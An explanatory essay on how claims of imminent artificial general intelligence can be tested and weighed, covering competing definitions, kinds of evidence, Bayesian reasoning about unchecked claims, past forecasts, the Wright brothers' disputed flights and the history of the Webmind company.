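# Claims of imminent artificial general intelligence: what evidence was asked for, and how researchers judged them

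## What claims of imminent AGI say, and what could support them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though the exact threshold is disputed. Since the late 1990s, companies, institutes and individuals have announced that they had achieved AGI or soon would. At a Stanford University conference in September 2003, the entrepreneur Marcos Guillen presented CCortex, a planned software emulation of the human cortex. Listeners asked who was paying for it and how it would handle language, and objected that he needed neurologists. According to Chou's notes in *Human Neural Network Simulation*, Guillen answered that he was funding it himself, that his staff were all programmers and that language was a problem "way ahead of us".

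How much such answers matter depends on what the speaker has claimed. A single announcement can contain several claims that need quite different evidence.

### Built, scheduled, or only short of money

"We have built AGI" is a claim about an existing machine, and it is the easiest claim to settle because the claimant can let outsiders test the machine on unfamiliar tasks. Success across the whole range of tasks that the definition covers would support the claim, and a clear failure within that range would count against it. Refusing to allow such tests also counts against the claim, though less, since firms have ordinary reasons for secrecy.

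"We will build it by 2030" is a forecast, and no test of today's systems can refute it. The relevant evidence is the forecaster's record, the pace at which similar systems have improved, and whether the forecaster met any milestones set in advance. The claim becomes testable when the date arrives, provided nobody has changed the definition. Forecast dates can vary widely with the definition used. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, cites expert surveys that predate the newest models. Their median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers was 2047, but they did not reach a 50% chance of full automation of labour until 2116.

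Forecasts can also have consequences before they come true. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, promises in its Charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead. The details are left to case-by-case agreements, but the Charter's example of a trigger is "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", which someone would have to estimate.

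The claim that a design is sufficient for AGI and lacks only funding is the hardest to disprove, because no failure can count against it until the project is funded. A small working version that improves measurably as it grows would support the claim, as would a published design detailed enough for outside specialists to check whether anything is missing. An admission that a central component does not exist yet would count against it, as would a fully funded project that produced nothing.

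### Which definition?

All of these claims depend on what the speaker means by AGI. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg coined it again in 2001 for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote. People who use the term have never agreed on its meaning. Musser's Scientific American article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks AGI came with the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text). It also quotes Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, who thinks a truly intelligent system would not have to take in the internet first.

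OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This is a test against the labour market, and a hard one to run. Somebody has to decide which occupations count, how good the output must be, how much supervision the system may have and at what cost, and Aguilera Briones points out that the Charter leaves these boundaries open. (Aguilera Briones also marks it down for leaving its position on autonomy unstated, which seems wrong, since "highly autonomous" is in the text.)

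Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, surveyed psychologists' definitions and boiled them down to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into mathematics. An agent sends actions to an environment and receives observations and rewards in return, a scheme loose enough to fit almost any game, puzzle or job. The agent's intelligence is a weighted sum of how well it does everywhere:

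Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which the definition caps at 1, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum runs over every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, which is how Legg and Hutter build in Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. The sum covers so many environments because it is meant to capture breadth of ability. Legg and Hutter remark that if somebody changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless without a good deal of human help.

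Nobody can calculate K in general, so real tests can only approximate the score. The score also has no pass mark. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This objection matters in practice because an agent that does well in simple environments and poorly in complex ones would rank lower if the environments were weighted more evenly.

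Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, compare AI systems with a "well-educated adult". They take ten abilities, including general knowledge, reasoning, memory and speed, from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists based on a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and 100% means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025, with zero for long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that equal weights are one choice among many, and that a total can be misleading because a system with 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia.

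A system might draft contracts, write software and run payrolls better than people do, but forget everything between sessions and work from notes. It would meet OpenAI's definition if jobs like these made up most of the economy's paid work. It would fail the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, who regard such workarounds as "capability contortions" that hide a missing faculty. Conversely, a system with all ten abilities of an educated adult would score 100% on their tests but could still fail OpenAI's definition, because educated adults do not outperform surgeons, electricians and tax lawyers at their own jobs, and the tests leave out physical skills and specialist know-how. A program that mastered any small simulated world within minutes but never learned to read might do well on Legg and Hutter's measure and fail both of the other definitions.

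The choice of definition can have financial consequences. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, and they object that the iPhone generates billions without being generally intelligent. Aguilera Briones took a typical claim, that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many tasks, and assessed it under five families of definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim could be certified only under a definition based on task performance. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so this is more an illustration than a test. The accompanying questions are still worth asking anyone who makes such a claim: who wrote the definition, who gains from a yes, who certifies it and who may change it afterwards?

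Even the word "general" is ambiguous. In psychology, it refers to the finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same pattern in language models. Among 19 models with results on the same five tests, one common factor accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with 40–60% in people. But this pattern describes a group of models, and a group of weak models could show it too, so it doesn't show whether any particular system has reached human level.

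### What each kind of evidence rules out

A press release doesn't rule out any possibility about what the machine can or can't do, but it records the wording and date of the claim. That record is useful if the claimant later describes the promise as milder than it was.

In a demonstration, a person in another room may be producing the output, and behaviour alone may not reveal this. Legg and Hutter's mathematical measure of intelligence allows the agent to be "a human pushing buttons on a keyboard", who would earn a human's score. Demonstrators can also rehearse the tasks or show only the attempts that worked. Letting the audience choose the tasks guards against rehearsal, and disconnecting the machine from any network rules out most hidden operators.

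A technical report is the developer's own account of a system and its tests. Specialists can use it to judge whether the method could work and whether the numbers are consistent, but the developer chooses which experiments to include and can still report selectively. A peer-reviewed paper has also passed review by independent specialists, who can spot bad reasoning and demand missing comparisons but are much less likely to catch a false number.

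A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It describes a system's performance with a number that others can compare, rather than with adjectives, and it prevents the developer from inventing an easier test afterwards. Developers can still prepare for the test, however. Hendrycks and colleagues write that companies sometimes "juice" their numbers by training on data very close to the test questions, and they suggest rephrasing the questions to see whether the score drops. Krakauer writes that once the leading systems score above 90%, a benchmark hardly distinguishes between them.

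Scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its tasks, memory and tools. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including the tools. They admit that a model then seems more intelligent with a better harness, much as a person would with a calculator.

A held-out test, whose tasks the developer never sees, rules out memorised answers but not long practice on tasks of the same type. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, describe a less visible problem in computer vision, where some authors raise their scores on benchmarks with hidden answers by using processing tricks that they leave out of both the paper and the public code. These scores are genuine, but they overstate how well the published method performs.

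In an independent evaluation, a party that neither built the system nor gains from the result runs the test, so the developer can't choose which runs to report. Running the system on the evaluator's own computers also rules out a hidden operator, which testing through the developer's website does not. Burnell and colleagues want outsiders to audit both the tasks and the results. They also want a representative sample of adults to take the same tests under the same conditions; without this comparison, calling a system "human-level" is partly guesswork.

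Replication means that other people get the same result from the published description, which rules out a lucky run and most kinds of fabrication. A failed replication proves less than a successful one. Hicsonmez and colleagues cite a researcher, Raff, who tried to replicate 255 machine-learning papers without looking at the authors' code and succeeded with 63.5% of them. When the authors helped, the rate rose to 85%, so some of the failures probably came from poor descriptions rather than false results. Most people who might try to replicate results from the largest AI models can't afford to train them.

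Released weights, the learned numbers inside a model, let outsiders run the system themselves, which confirms that it exists and rules out a hidden operator. They don't reveal what the developer trained the model on, so a model that had learned the test answers could still reproduce its high score. Released code helps more, but *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out that working code can produce results without having produced the ones in the paper. It also cites a study of nearly 750 machine-learning papers at security conferences, in which only 40% of the papers came with code or other materials, and only 44% of those ran.

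Openness is not clearly growing, either. Hicsonmez and colleagues report that the share of papers with public training code at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, fell from 47% in 2024 to 36% in 2025. Many more of the code links failed to download in 2025, which may explain part of the drop.

Formal verification, in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof, is the strictest and narrowest kind of evidence. The result does not depend on who wrote the proof or how many failed attempts came before it. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem people care about. A checked proof establishes the theorem, but not that a machine found the proof unaided, let alone that the machine is generally intelligent.

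### What peer reviewers do and do not do

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. Under the handbook of one conference, NeurIPS (2026), authors submit an anonymous paper with up to nine pages of main text. Reviewers, also anonymous, declare conflicts of interest, bid for papers in their area and grade each paper they review from 1 to 4 for quality, clarity, significance and originality. They also give an overall score and rate their own confidence. After the authors reply and a discussion follows, an area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, and a more senior colleague decide whether to accept the paper.

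Reviewers do not have to read the supplementary material. Authors do not have to submit code, and when they do, the handbook lets reviewers choose whether to run it and warns them about security. A reviewer may report being "fairly confident", 3 out of 5, even if "Math/other details were not carefully checked." For theoretical papers, NeurIPS (2026) asks reviewers in separate guidelines to examine the core arguments, but does not expect them to verify every line.

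Reviewers rarely examine code even when they have it. Hicsonmez and colleagues handled 74 submissions as area chairs at recent computer-vision conferences, and sixteen included some code. Of the 48 reviews of those sixteen, two mentioned the code, and only to express appreciation. This is a small sample from one field, but the reasons apply more widely. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) says that conference timetables are short, and that even journal reviewers often lack the time or computing power to repeat an experiment. Journals and conferences therefore trust the reported results.

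Some conferences run a separate, optional check called artifact evaluation, usually after a paper is accepted, in which volunteers test whether the code works. AI may reduce the work of checking papers thoroughly. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, had AI agents audit 36 conference papers with 133 tables and figures, and raised 20 issues with the authors after human reviewers had approved them. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) goes further, proposing that the conference's own AI system run the experiments first and write the account that reviewers read. Neither approach is routine yet, and neither would help much with a model whose developer keeps the code private.

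Acceptance of a paper means that a few specialists found it sound and interesting as written. Rejection does not prove that a paper is wrong, and NeurIPS warns area chairs that unfashionable subjects often fail to get fair treatment. The conference also lets authors post a preprint, a version made public without peer review, so a claim can become famous before any reviewer has read it.

### Why people ask about money and staff

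Anonymous review makes it hard for reviewers to ask the questions that Guillen's audience asked. NeurIPS does require a statement of funding and competing interests covering the previous 36 months, but only in the final version of an accepted paper, after the reviewers have finished. This seems tolerable for an ordinary paper, but it leaves reviewers without a good deal of relevant information when someone claims to have built AGI, or to need only money to build it.

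One reason to ask about funding is that it can create a conflict of interest. A founder who is raising capital gains as soon as investors believe the claim, which may be years before anybody can test it. Aguilera Briones compares a definition of AGI from a company that profits by it to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates, which people would rightly distrust whatever its technical merits. The conflict doesn't make the claim false, but it is a good reason to ask for more outside checking. Guillen paid for the work personally, which removed the pressure to please investors but also meant that no investor had examined the plan.

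The other reason is feasibility. Large AI systems need computers, electricity and engineers, and somebody has to pay for them. If a company's accounts show that it never had the money for the machine it describes, the claim is doubtful before any test. Staffing matters too, since a plan to copy the cortex without neurologists needs another source of neuroscience. Guillen replied that the research already existed and nobody had put it together, which is not absurd and gives critics something specific to check. A lack of money or skill can be enough to reject a claim, but having plenty of both shows only that the attempt was possible.

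## How to weigh a claim that cannot be checked

Outsiders often can't rule out a claim of AGI by checking the company's money and staff. The company has both and says that its machine works, but it won't let anyone test it. Outsiders can't settle such a claim, but they can still estimate how likely it is to be true. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, shows how far each new piece of evidence should move the estimate.

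### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 10% equals odds of 1 to 9.

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after considering it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

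Here is an example with invented numbers. Before an unknown startup says anything, the odds that it has AGI are 1 to 999. The startup then announces AGI in a press release. A company that had AGI would probably do this, but so would many companies that were mistaken or bluffing, so the release gets a likelihood ratio of 2. The odds rise to 2 to 999, a probability of about 0.2%. An independent evaluator then gives the system a held-out test, and it passes. If a real AGI is 100 times as likely to pass as anything else the startup might have, the odds rise to 200 to 999, a probability of about 17%.

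Suppose the press release comes from a leading laboratory, for which the prior odds are 1 to 9. The release alone raises the odds to 2 to 9, or about 18%, which is slightly higher than the startup's probability after it passed a hard test. If the laboratory's system passes the same test, the probability rises to about 96%. Giving the laboratory a higher prior can look like snobbery, and it is snobbery if the prior rests on the laboratory's fame rather than its computers, staff and earlier results.

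Someone who gives a claim a prior probability of exactly zero has decided in advance to ignore all evidence for it, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero.

### Ten press releases are not ten pieces of evidence

Any company can write ten press releases, so ten of them shouldn't be enough to make the startup's claim more likely true than false. But if each has a likelihood ratio of 2, multiplying the ratios seems to give 1,024, which would be enough.

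Once a company has announced AGI, a second announcement is hardly more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, because a founder who is sincerely deluded will repeat the claim as readily as one who is right. The likelihood ratio for the second announcement is therefore close to 1, and it is a mistake to give every announcement the ratio that the first one had.

The same problem is harder to notice when the evidence looks varied. Twenty newspapers may all have relied on one press release. A developer may report high scores on five benchmarks, but if it trained the model on near-copies of the questions, that one fault explains all five scores. An independent evaluation adds more evidence than a sixth score from the developer would, because it is less likely to share a fault with the first five.

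### What makes a claim "extraordinary"?

People often respond to surprising announcements with the slogan "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". The idea comes from arguments about religion. In 1748 the philosopher David Hume wrote that testimony cannot establish a miracle unless it would be "more miraculous" for the testimony to be false than for the event to have happened. Hume's test is close to Bayes' rule. Suppose that one startup in 1,000 has AGI and that a startup with AGI would be certain to announce it. An announcement would then be more likely true than false only if fewer than one in 999 startups without AGI would announce the same thing.

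In 1812 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that the more extraordinary an event is, the stronger the proof it needs. His example was an urn of a million balls, one black and the rest white. Suppose someone draws a ball, and a witness who names the wrong colour one time in a hundred reports that it is black. The report has a likelihood ratio of 99, but the prior odds were 1 to 999,999, so the chance that the witness is right is about one in 10,000.

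The astronomer Carl Sagan made the slogan "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" famous in 1979, in a book that discussed levitation and alien visitors. Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, complains that Sagan never defined "extraordinary", which lets people use the slogan against anything that departs from majority opinion. One of Deming's examples is the hypothesis that a comet or asteroid struck North America 12,900 years ago and cooled the climate. Physical evidence for it included iridium and glass spherules in the sediment, but two critics still called it an extraordinary claim and warned that "spectacular stories" use up scientific credibility.

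Deming's remedy, taken from Hume, is to call a claim extraordinary only when a huge number of observations contradict it exactly. The claim that a stone will float in the air when released would qualify. The claim that a machine could fly would not have qualified, even before anyone had built one, because the stones people had watched falling had no wings or engines. Deming's standard is so strict that earlier failures no longer count if an experimenter changes even one condition.

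Earlier failed claims of AGI are still evidence against a new one, though weaker evidence when the new system is different. Disregarding them because of that difference seems too generous, since every new AI system differs from the last in some respect. No claim of AGI could then be extraordinary, however many similar claims had failed.

*Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence (ECREE), Part 1* (2012) defends the slogan with a Bayesian reading, in which a probability measures how likely a statement is given what someone already knows. An extraordinary claim is one with low prior odds, and extraordinary evidence is evidence with a high likelihood ratio. The startup's claim needs a combined likelihood ratio of 999 to reach even odds and about 19,000 to reach 95%, while the laboratory's needs 9 and 171. This replaces the undefined word "extraordinary" with a number and holds all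 claims to one standard. It still requires judgement, because two careful people can choose different priors, but they can at least see that they disagree about the prior.

### Choosing a prior from past predictions

The obvious way to choose a prior is to collect similar claims from the past and count how many came true. For forecasts of human-level AI, the best-known attempt is *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). It used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, compiled by researchers at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI. Ninety-five gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range.

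The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. Many fell 16 to 25 years ahead, including 21 of the 62 forecasts labelled "expert" and 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert". The fifteen forecasts that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also found no support for the popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

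Researchers had good reasons to expect forecasts of human-level AI to be poor. Experts judge best when they quickly learn whether they were right, and these forecasters had almost no such feedback. Many forecasters also assumed that faster computers would be enough, without showing that AI needed no new ideas.

However, the comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column recording how each forecaster arrived at a date, and they agreed this was an error. They had counted some forecasters, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong then re-sorted the forecasters by field. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25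 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers, though the samples were small.

The collection also has problems. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version with only 65 entries, which omits duplicates and some data that seemed biased. Public statements in it tended to give dates very roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people did, as one would expect if people with exciting predictions are keener to publish them. Muehlhauser (2016) found that about 70% of the forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists, or people a single interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

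Muehlhauser also found that some famous examples of early hype are doubtful. In 1970, Life magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 42% expected human-level machines to take more than fifty years.

Laplace's rule puts the chance of success after n failures and no successes at 1 in n + 2. Fifteen failed forecasts would give the next one a chance of 1 in 17, or about 6%. This is at most a rough starting point, because the rule treats the forecasts as independent, and many of these forecasters knew each other. The estimate also applies to the whole field. A startup that says it has already built AGI should get a much lower prior, since the field can succeed while the startup fails.

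### When the record goes out of date

A record of failed predictions is weaker evidence when the technology has changed. In 2022, forecasters in a large tournament estimated how well language models would soon do on three benchmarks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, subject experts gave probabilities of 21% to 44% to the results that models went on to achieve. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, gave only 7% to 20%. Assuming from history that AI forecasts are always hype would have led to poor predictions in this case.

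People who volunteer striking predictions tend to err in the other direction. jessicata's *2025 in AI predictions* scored a collection of forecasts about 2025 and found that most were too optimistic, though it noted that optimists are more likely to make such forecasts. One forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical problems worth $1 million each, during 2025. None did that year, but Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that an internal OpenAI model solved one in September 2026. The forecast was wrong about the date, but a reader who dismissed it as hype would have badly underestimated the technology.

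New capabilities should raise the prior probability that a developer is close to artificial general intelligence, with the largest increase for the laboratories that produced them and a smaller one for a startup that rents its models from one of those laboratories. Excitement about AI also encourages false announcements, which makes the next press release weaker evidence.

### When silence counts against a claim

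The absence of a paper or demonstration is also evidence, and its strength depends on what the claimant would have done if the claim were true. Suppose a startup seeking investors announces AGI but shows nobody the machine. A demonstration would bring in money, so if the startup had AGI, there might be only a 20% chance that it would keep the machine hidden. If it didn't have AGI, the chance of it showing nothing might be 95%. The likelihood ratio is 0.21, so the lack of a demonstration cuts the odds that the claim is true almost fivefold. A rich laboratory with rivals eager to copy it might stay silent 80% of the time even if its claim were true. With the same 95% figure for a false claim, the ratio is 0.84, and silence lowers the odds by only 16%.

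Patents, security and a pending sale are good reasons to hide how a machine works, but weaker reasons to refuse a test in which outsiders see only the machine's answers.

Silence can also be evidence about whether an unannounced project exists. In 2007 some people suspected that Google was secretly building AGI. Goertzel, in *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?*, doubted it after visiting the company to give a talk. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, introduced him with a joke about having pencilled in human-level intelligence for 2030, after which a colleague scheduled the Macintosh version for 90 days later. Goertzel reasoned that if a serious project existed, Google had either trained dozens of scientists to be "really good actors" or hidden the team from its main research staff, and he thought both unlikely.

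This is a good way to argue from silence because it states what would have to be true for the silence to be misleading. The argument is strongest when many people would have to keep a secret. Goertzel wrote that he had looked for evidence against his view and found none, though a short visit by the head of a small AGI company was a limited search.

Goertzel's other argument has held up less well. He wrote that Google would be more likely to buy an AGI than build one, because its culture was about coding and data, whereas AGI needed a deep understanding of cognition. Google did buy the AI company DeepMind in 2014, but coding and data have taken AI much further than he expected.

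The lack of a public AGI is now weaker evidence about what the laboratories have built. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports a result from an unreleased research version of its model Claude, and OpenAI's solution to the Millennium Prize problem also came from an internal model. Outsiders know that such models exist mainly because the companies chose to mention them.

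### The Wright brothers

Wilbur and Orville Wright first flew a powered aeroplane on 17 December 1903. In October 1905 they flew 24 miles without landing over a field near Dayton, Ohio. Most people did not believe them until 1908.

In January 1906, Scientific American's *The Wright Aeroplane and its Fabled Performance* doubted the Wrights' flights because the newspapers had not reported them. It argued that Dayton was a fairly large town and that an American reporter "comes down the chimney when the door is locked in his face", so the newspapers would surely have found out. But the newspapers had heard about the flights and not believed them, so the magazine was treating their disbelief as independent support for its own. In *They Wouldn't Believe the Wrights Had Flown*, Kelly interviewed a former Dayton city editor, who recalled that people who had seen the aeroplane from passing trolley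 cars used to visit the office and ask why the paper printed nothing.

Sources disagree about how far the brothers were to blame. Kelly, their authorised biographer, denies that they were secretive and points out that they invited reporters to a trial in 1904, at which the engine failed. But Smithsonian magazine's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and his Great White Bird* reports that they stopped flying after 1905 because they feared others would steal their technology. Both accounts can be right, because neighbours could watch freely in 1904 and 1905, but anyone who asked for proof in the next two years got no demonstration.

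A low prior was also reasonable. The US War Department had received many proposals for flying machines and perpetual-motion machines, and it answered the Wrights with form letters. People retell the Wrights' story rather than the other inventors' because the Wrights were right. The department's mistake was checking so little. In 1905 it told the Wrights that it would take no action until somebody produced a machine that could fly level and carry an operator. They had already done so, but the department did not agree to a contract until 1908.

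Checking the Wrights' flights took little effort. In December 1905 Henry Weaver, an Ohio man who had never heard of the Wrights, went to Dayton at the request of a relative in Paris. He talked to a banker's family and a farmer who had seen the flights, and was convinced before he left. *Scientific American* sent questions to 17 witnesses and received 11 replies. The magazine accepted the flights in *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Performances* (1906), less than three months after its sceptical article. Public demonstrations in France and Virginia in 1908 convinced nearly everyone else.

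The journalist Dylan Matthews made a similar mistake about AI. In 2015 he wrote an article treating concern about advanced AI as a distraction from helping the world's poorest people. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, he explains that he had assumed computer scientists, banks and insurers would be reacting if the matter were serious, but they turned out to be worse at prediction than he had thought. He is still extremely sceptical of forecasts of 30% annual economic growth, but now gives them a small probability instead of zero.

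### When a cheap check is worth making

Nobody has time to investigate every claim. Whether a claim is worth checking depends on how much time and money the check would take, how likely the claim is to be true, and how much would be lost by missing a true one.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an investor is considering 1,000 startups. Each has a 0.2% chance of having AGI, as in the first example, so about two of them have it. Missing one that does costs the investor $1 million. A quick test on fresh tasks costs $300. A real AGI passes it 90% of the time and any other system 0.9% of the time, which gives the likelihood ratio of 100 used earlier. A full evaluation costs $50,000 and shows for certain whether a startup has AGI.

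| Policy | Cost of checking | Expected loss from missed claims | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ignore everyone | $0 | $2 million | $2 million |
| Quick test, then full evaluation of those that pass | $0.84 million | $0.2 million | $1.04 million |
| Full evaluation of everyone | $50 million | $0 | $50 million |

About eleven startups pass the quick test, and nine of them don't have AGI, so a startup that passes has only a 17% chance of having it. But the investor now has eleven companies to examine properly instead of a thousand. With these costs, the quick test stops being worthwhile when the prior probability that a startup has AGI falls below about 0.09%. A reader with no money or decision at stake loses little by waiting for somebody else to check.

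Asking whether a company would allow the test costs even less. If a startup seeking investors says no, and the refusal has the same ratio of 0.21 as in the earlier example, the probability that its claim is true falls from 0.2% to about 0.04%. The investor can then save the $300.

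## Webmind, 1997–2001: a company that scheduled a thinking machine

Intelligenesis Corporation, later renamed Webmind Inc., was a New York software company that tried to build a thinking machine and pay for it by selling simpler products. Ben Goertzel, who had taught mathematics, psychology and computer science at universities, started it in 1997 with the former Wall Street analyst Lisa Pazer and four others. The company raised roughly $20 million, employed 130 people at its peak and closed on 2 April 2001. The machine was unfinished, but Goertzel believed another nine months to two years of funding would produce a first version.

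### A mind made of small programs

Goertzel's theory of mind, which he called the psynet model, described a mind as a large population of small, simple agents. Each agent looks for patterns in the outside world or in other agents, and can create a new agent to record a pattern it finds. Agents pass attention to related agents, and the system deletes those that prove useless. In this model, a thought or feeling is a group of agents that keep one another going.

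Goertzel's *Webmind* (2001) argues that minds need reasoning largely because they can't remember everything. For example, a mind that has seen many birds fly keeps the pattern "birds fly" and forgets most of the birds. Even if it has no memory of a bird falling, it can combine "birds fly" with "flying objects can fall" and conclude that birds can fall.

The software was called the Webmind AI Engine. Its main agents were nodes, which stood for things like words, concepts and actions, and links, which stood for relations between them. A link typically carried one number for the strength of the relation and another for the system's confidence in it. Agents called wanderers moved around the network and built new links. The programmers grouped all these agents into modules for functions such as reasoning, language, numerical data, and feelings and goals. One process found loose associations to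 guide the reasoning, while another created new concepts by simulating natural selection, which the reasoning module then evaluated. Goertzel expected general intelligence to emerge from the interaction between modules.

Goertzel's theory, the psynet model, left most of the engineering open. *Digital Intuition*, an overview he was finishing as the company collapsed, describes the model as a framework compatible with "a vast number of possible AI systems". A failed program therefore couldn't refute the theory, and the theory gave little reason to expect any particular program to work. His first attempt, in 1994, produced no interesting behaviour, which he blamed partly on a programming language that could support only a small network.

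### Several deadlines and no exam

Goertzel promised in his early writing to put a public prototype on his website in mid-1997, according to the blog post *webmind is terrible thing to waste* (2008). By the spring of 2001, sources differed on the date for the finished machine. In a statement warning of bankruptcy, Webmind Inc. gave mid-2002 for an AI Engine intended to display "true human-level intelligence". *Digital Intuition* scheduled version 1.0 for autumn 2002 and version 2.0, which would prove theorems and improve its own code, for December 2003.

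The company's statement would also have led readers to expect a much cleverer machine in 2002 than its designer, Goertzel, did. In *Webmind*, he expected the first version to be "significantly stupider than humans overall", though better in many particular areas, and thought that a version to rival humans might take a couple of years more.

Goertzel defined intelligence as "the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment". He had no IQ test for Webmind, and argued that nobody could design one until there were many intelligent programs of the same type. He listed six goals for version 1.0, including conversing in simple English, learning people's preferences and predicting economic data. Outsiders could have tested version 1.0 against most of these goals, but it did not exist.

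### How the investors decided

Pazer's family provided the first money in early 1998, enough for about three months. Then a Wall Street Journal columnist wrote about the company, and wealthy readers sent enough money to keep it running for another six months, as Goertzel recalls in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (2001). A small Chicago venture-capital firm, where a friend of Pazer's brother-in-law was a partner, invested in early 1999. Andy Siciliano, a former head of foreign exchange at UBS, became chief executive that year and brought in his own money and his friends'.

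By Goertzel's account, only a few of the early investors understood the project, including two psychologists he knew. Most of the others invested because the team looked clever and the internet boom was at its height. A partner at the Chicago firm used to call Webmind "the best cocktail party investment you'll ever see", because the investors would be rich if the machine worked, and if it failed they could say they had been in on "a really interesting swindle". That pitch would work equally well for a sound design and a hopeless one, so the $20 million is hardly evidence that the design was sound.

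The investors did see some technical evidence, but it was about the stock market. Pazer had asked Goertzel whether his software could read the news and predict prices, and he said this was easy compared with human-level intelligence. The resulting product, Market Predictor, was supposed to fund the company until the thinking machine was ready. John Rogers, a trade-press reporter apparently writing in late 1998, described early tests in which Intelligenesis took five trading models that used only numerical indicators and compared their results with and without Webmind's data from text. With the text data, profitability rose by 300% to more than 1,100%, and the share of winning trades rose from 57% to about 84%.

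Intelligenesis was reporting on its own product, and Rogers gave no test period and no indication that the models had been tested on data their designers hadn't already seen. Results this good should also have made the program easy to sell, or made its owners rich. But the company struggled to find buyers, and by 2001 the Market Predictor was running one small hedge fund. Goertzel said this was because so many frauds and self-deceived people offer market predictors that hardly anyone believes a real one. That is plausible, but sellers of thinking machines face much the same problem.

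Even flawless predictions would have been weak evidence about the thinking machine, because the product that made them did not use the full AI Engine. The programmers had found that a simpler program could analyse the news. They found the same with the Webmind Classification System, which sorted documents by topic. Goertzel writes that it used "fairly standard machine-learning categorization techniques", along with some of the engine's code and other new methods. The engine also supplied some products with rules about how words and concepts were related, a sort of elaborate thesaurus. But the company left most of the engine out whenever it needed something fast enough to sell.

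### What outsiders could read

Goertzel had described the psynet model in four academic books before he started the company, and Kluwer published another, *Creating Internet Intelligence*, in 2001. He put design overviews and the opening chapters of *Digital Intuition* on his website, but the full manuscript went only to selected people who agreed to keep it confidential. Webmind never released a working general system or experimental results that another group could repeat. Goertzel conceded that the book wouldn't convince every reader and that only a completed system would persuade a sceptic.

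Reporters mostly repeated what the company told them. Sherwood interviewed Karin Verspoor, who ran Webmind's natural-language engineering, for *Artificial IQ* (2000), an article in a local Princeton newspaper. The article described the program as "still in its infancy" but reported Verspoor's view that it would eventually think much as humans do, with far greater capacity. It also reported that the company had signed its first commercial partnership a week earlier, in June 2000. Rogers had previously reported that Webmind would be ready for commercial use by the end of January, apparently January 1999. Neither reporter quoted an AI researcher from outside the company.

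Academic attention came late. A social-simulation journal published Reschke's review of *Creating Internet Intelligence* after the company had closed. Reschke praised the book as the work of an exceptional thinker and called it "largely non-formal". The review's only criticism was that the book neglected principles of evolution. It covered the ideas but not whether the software had worked.

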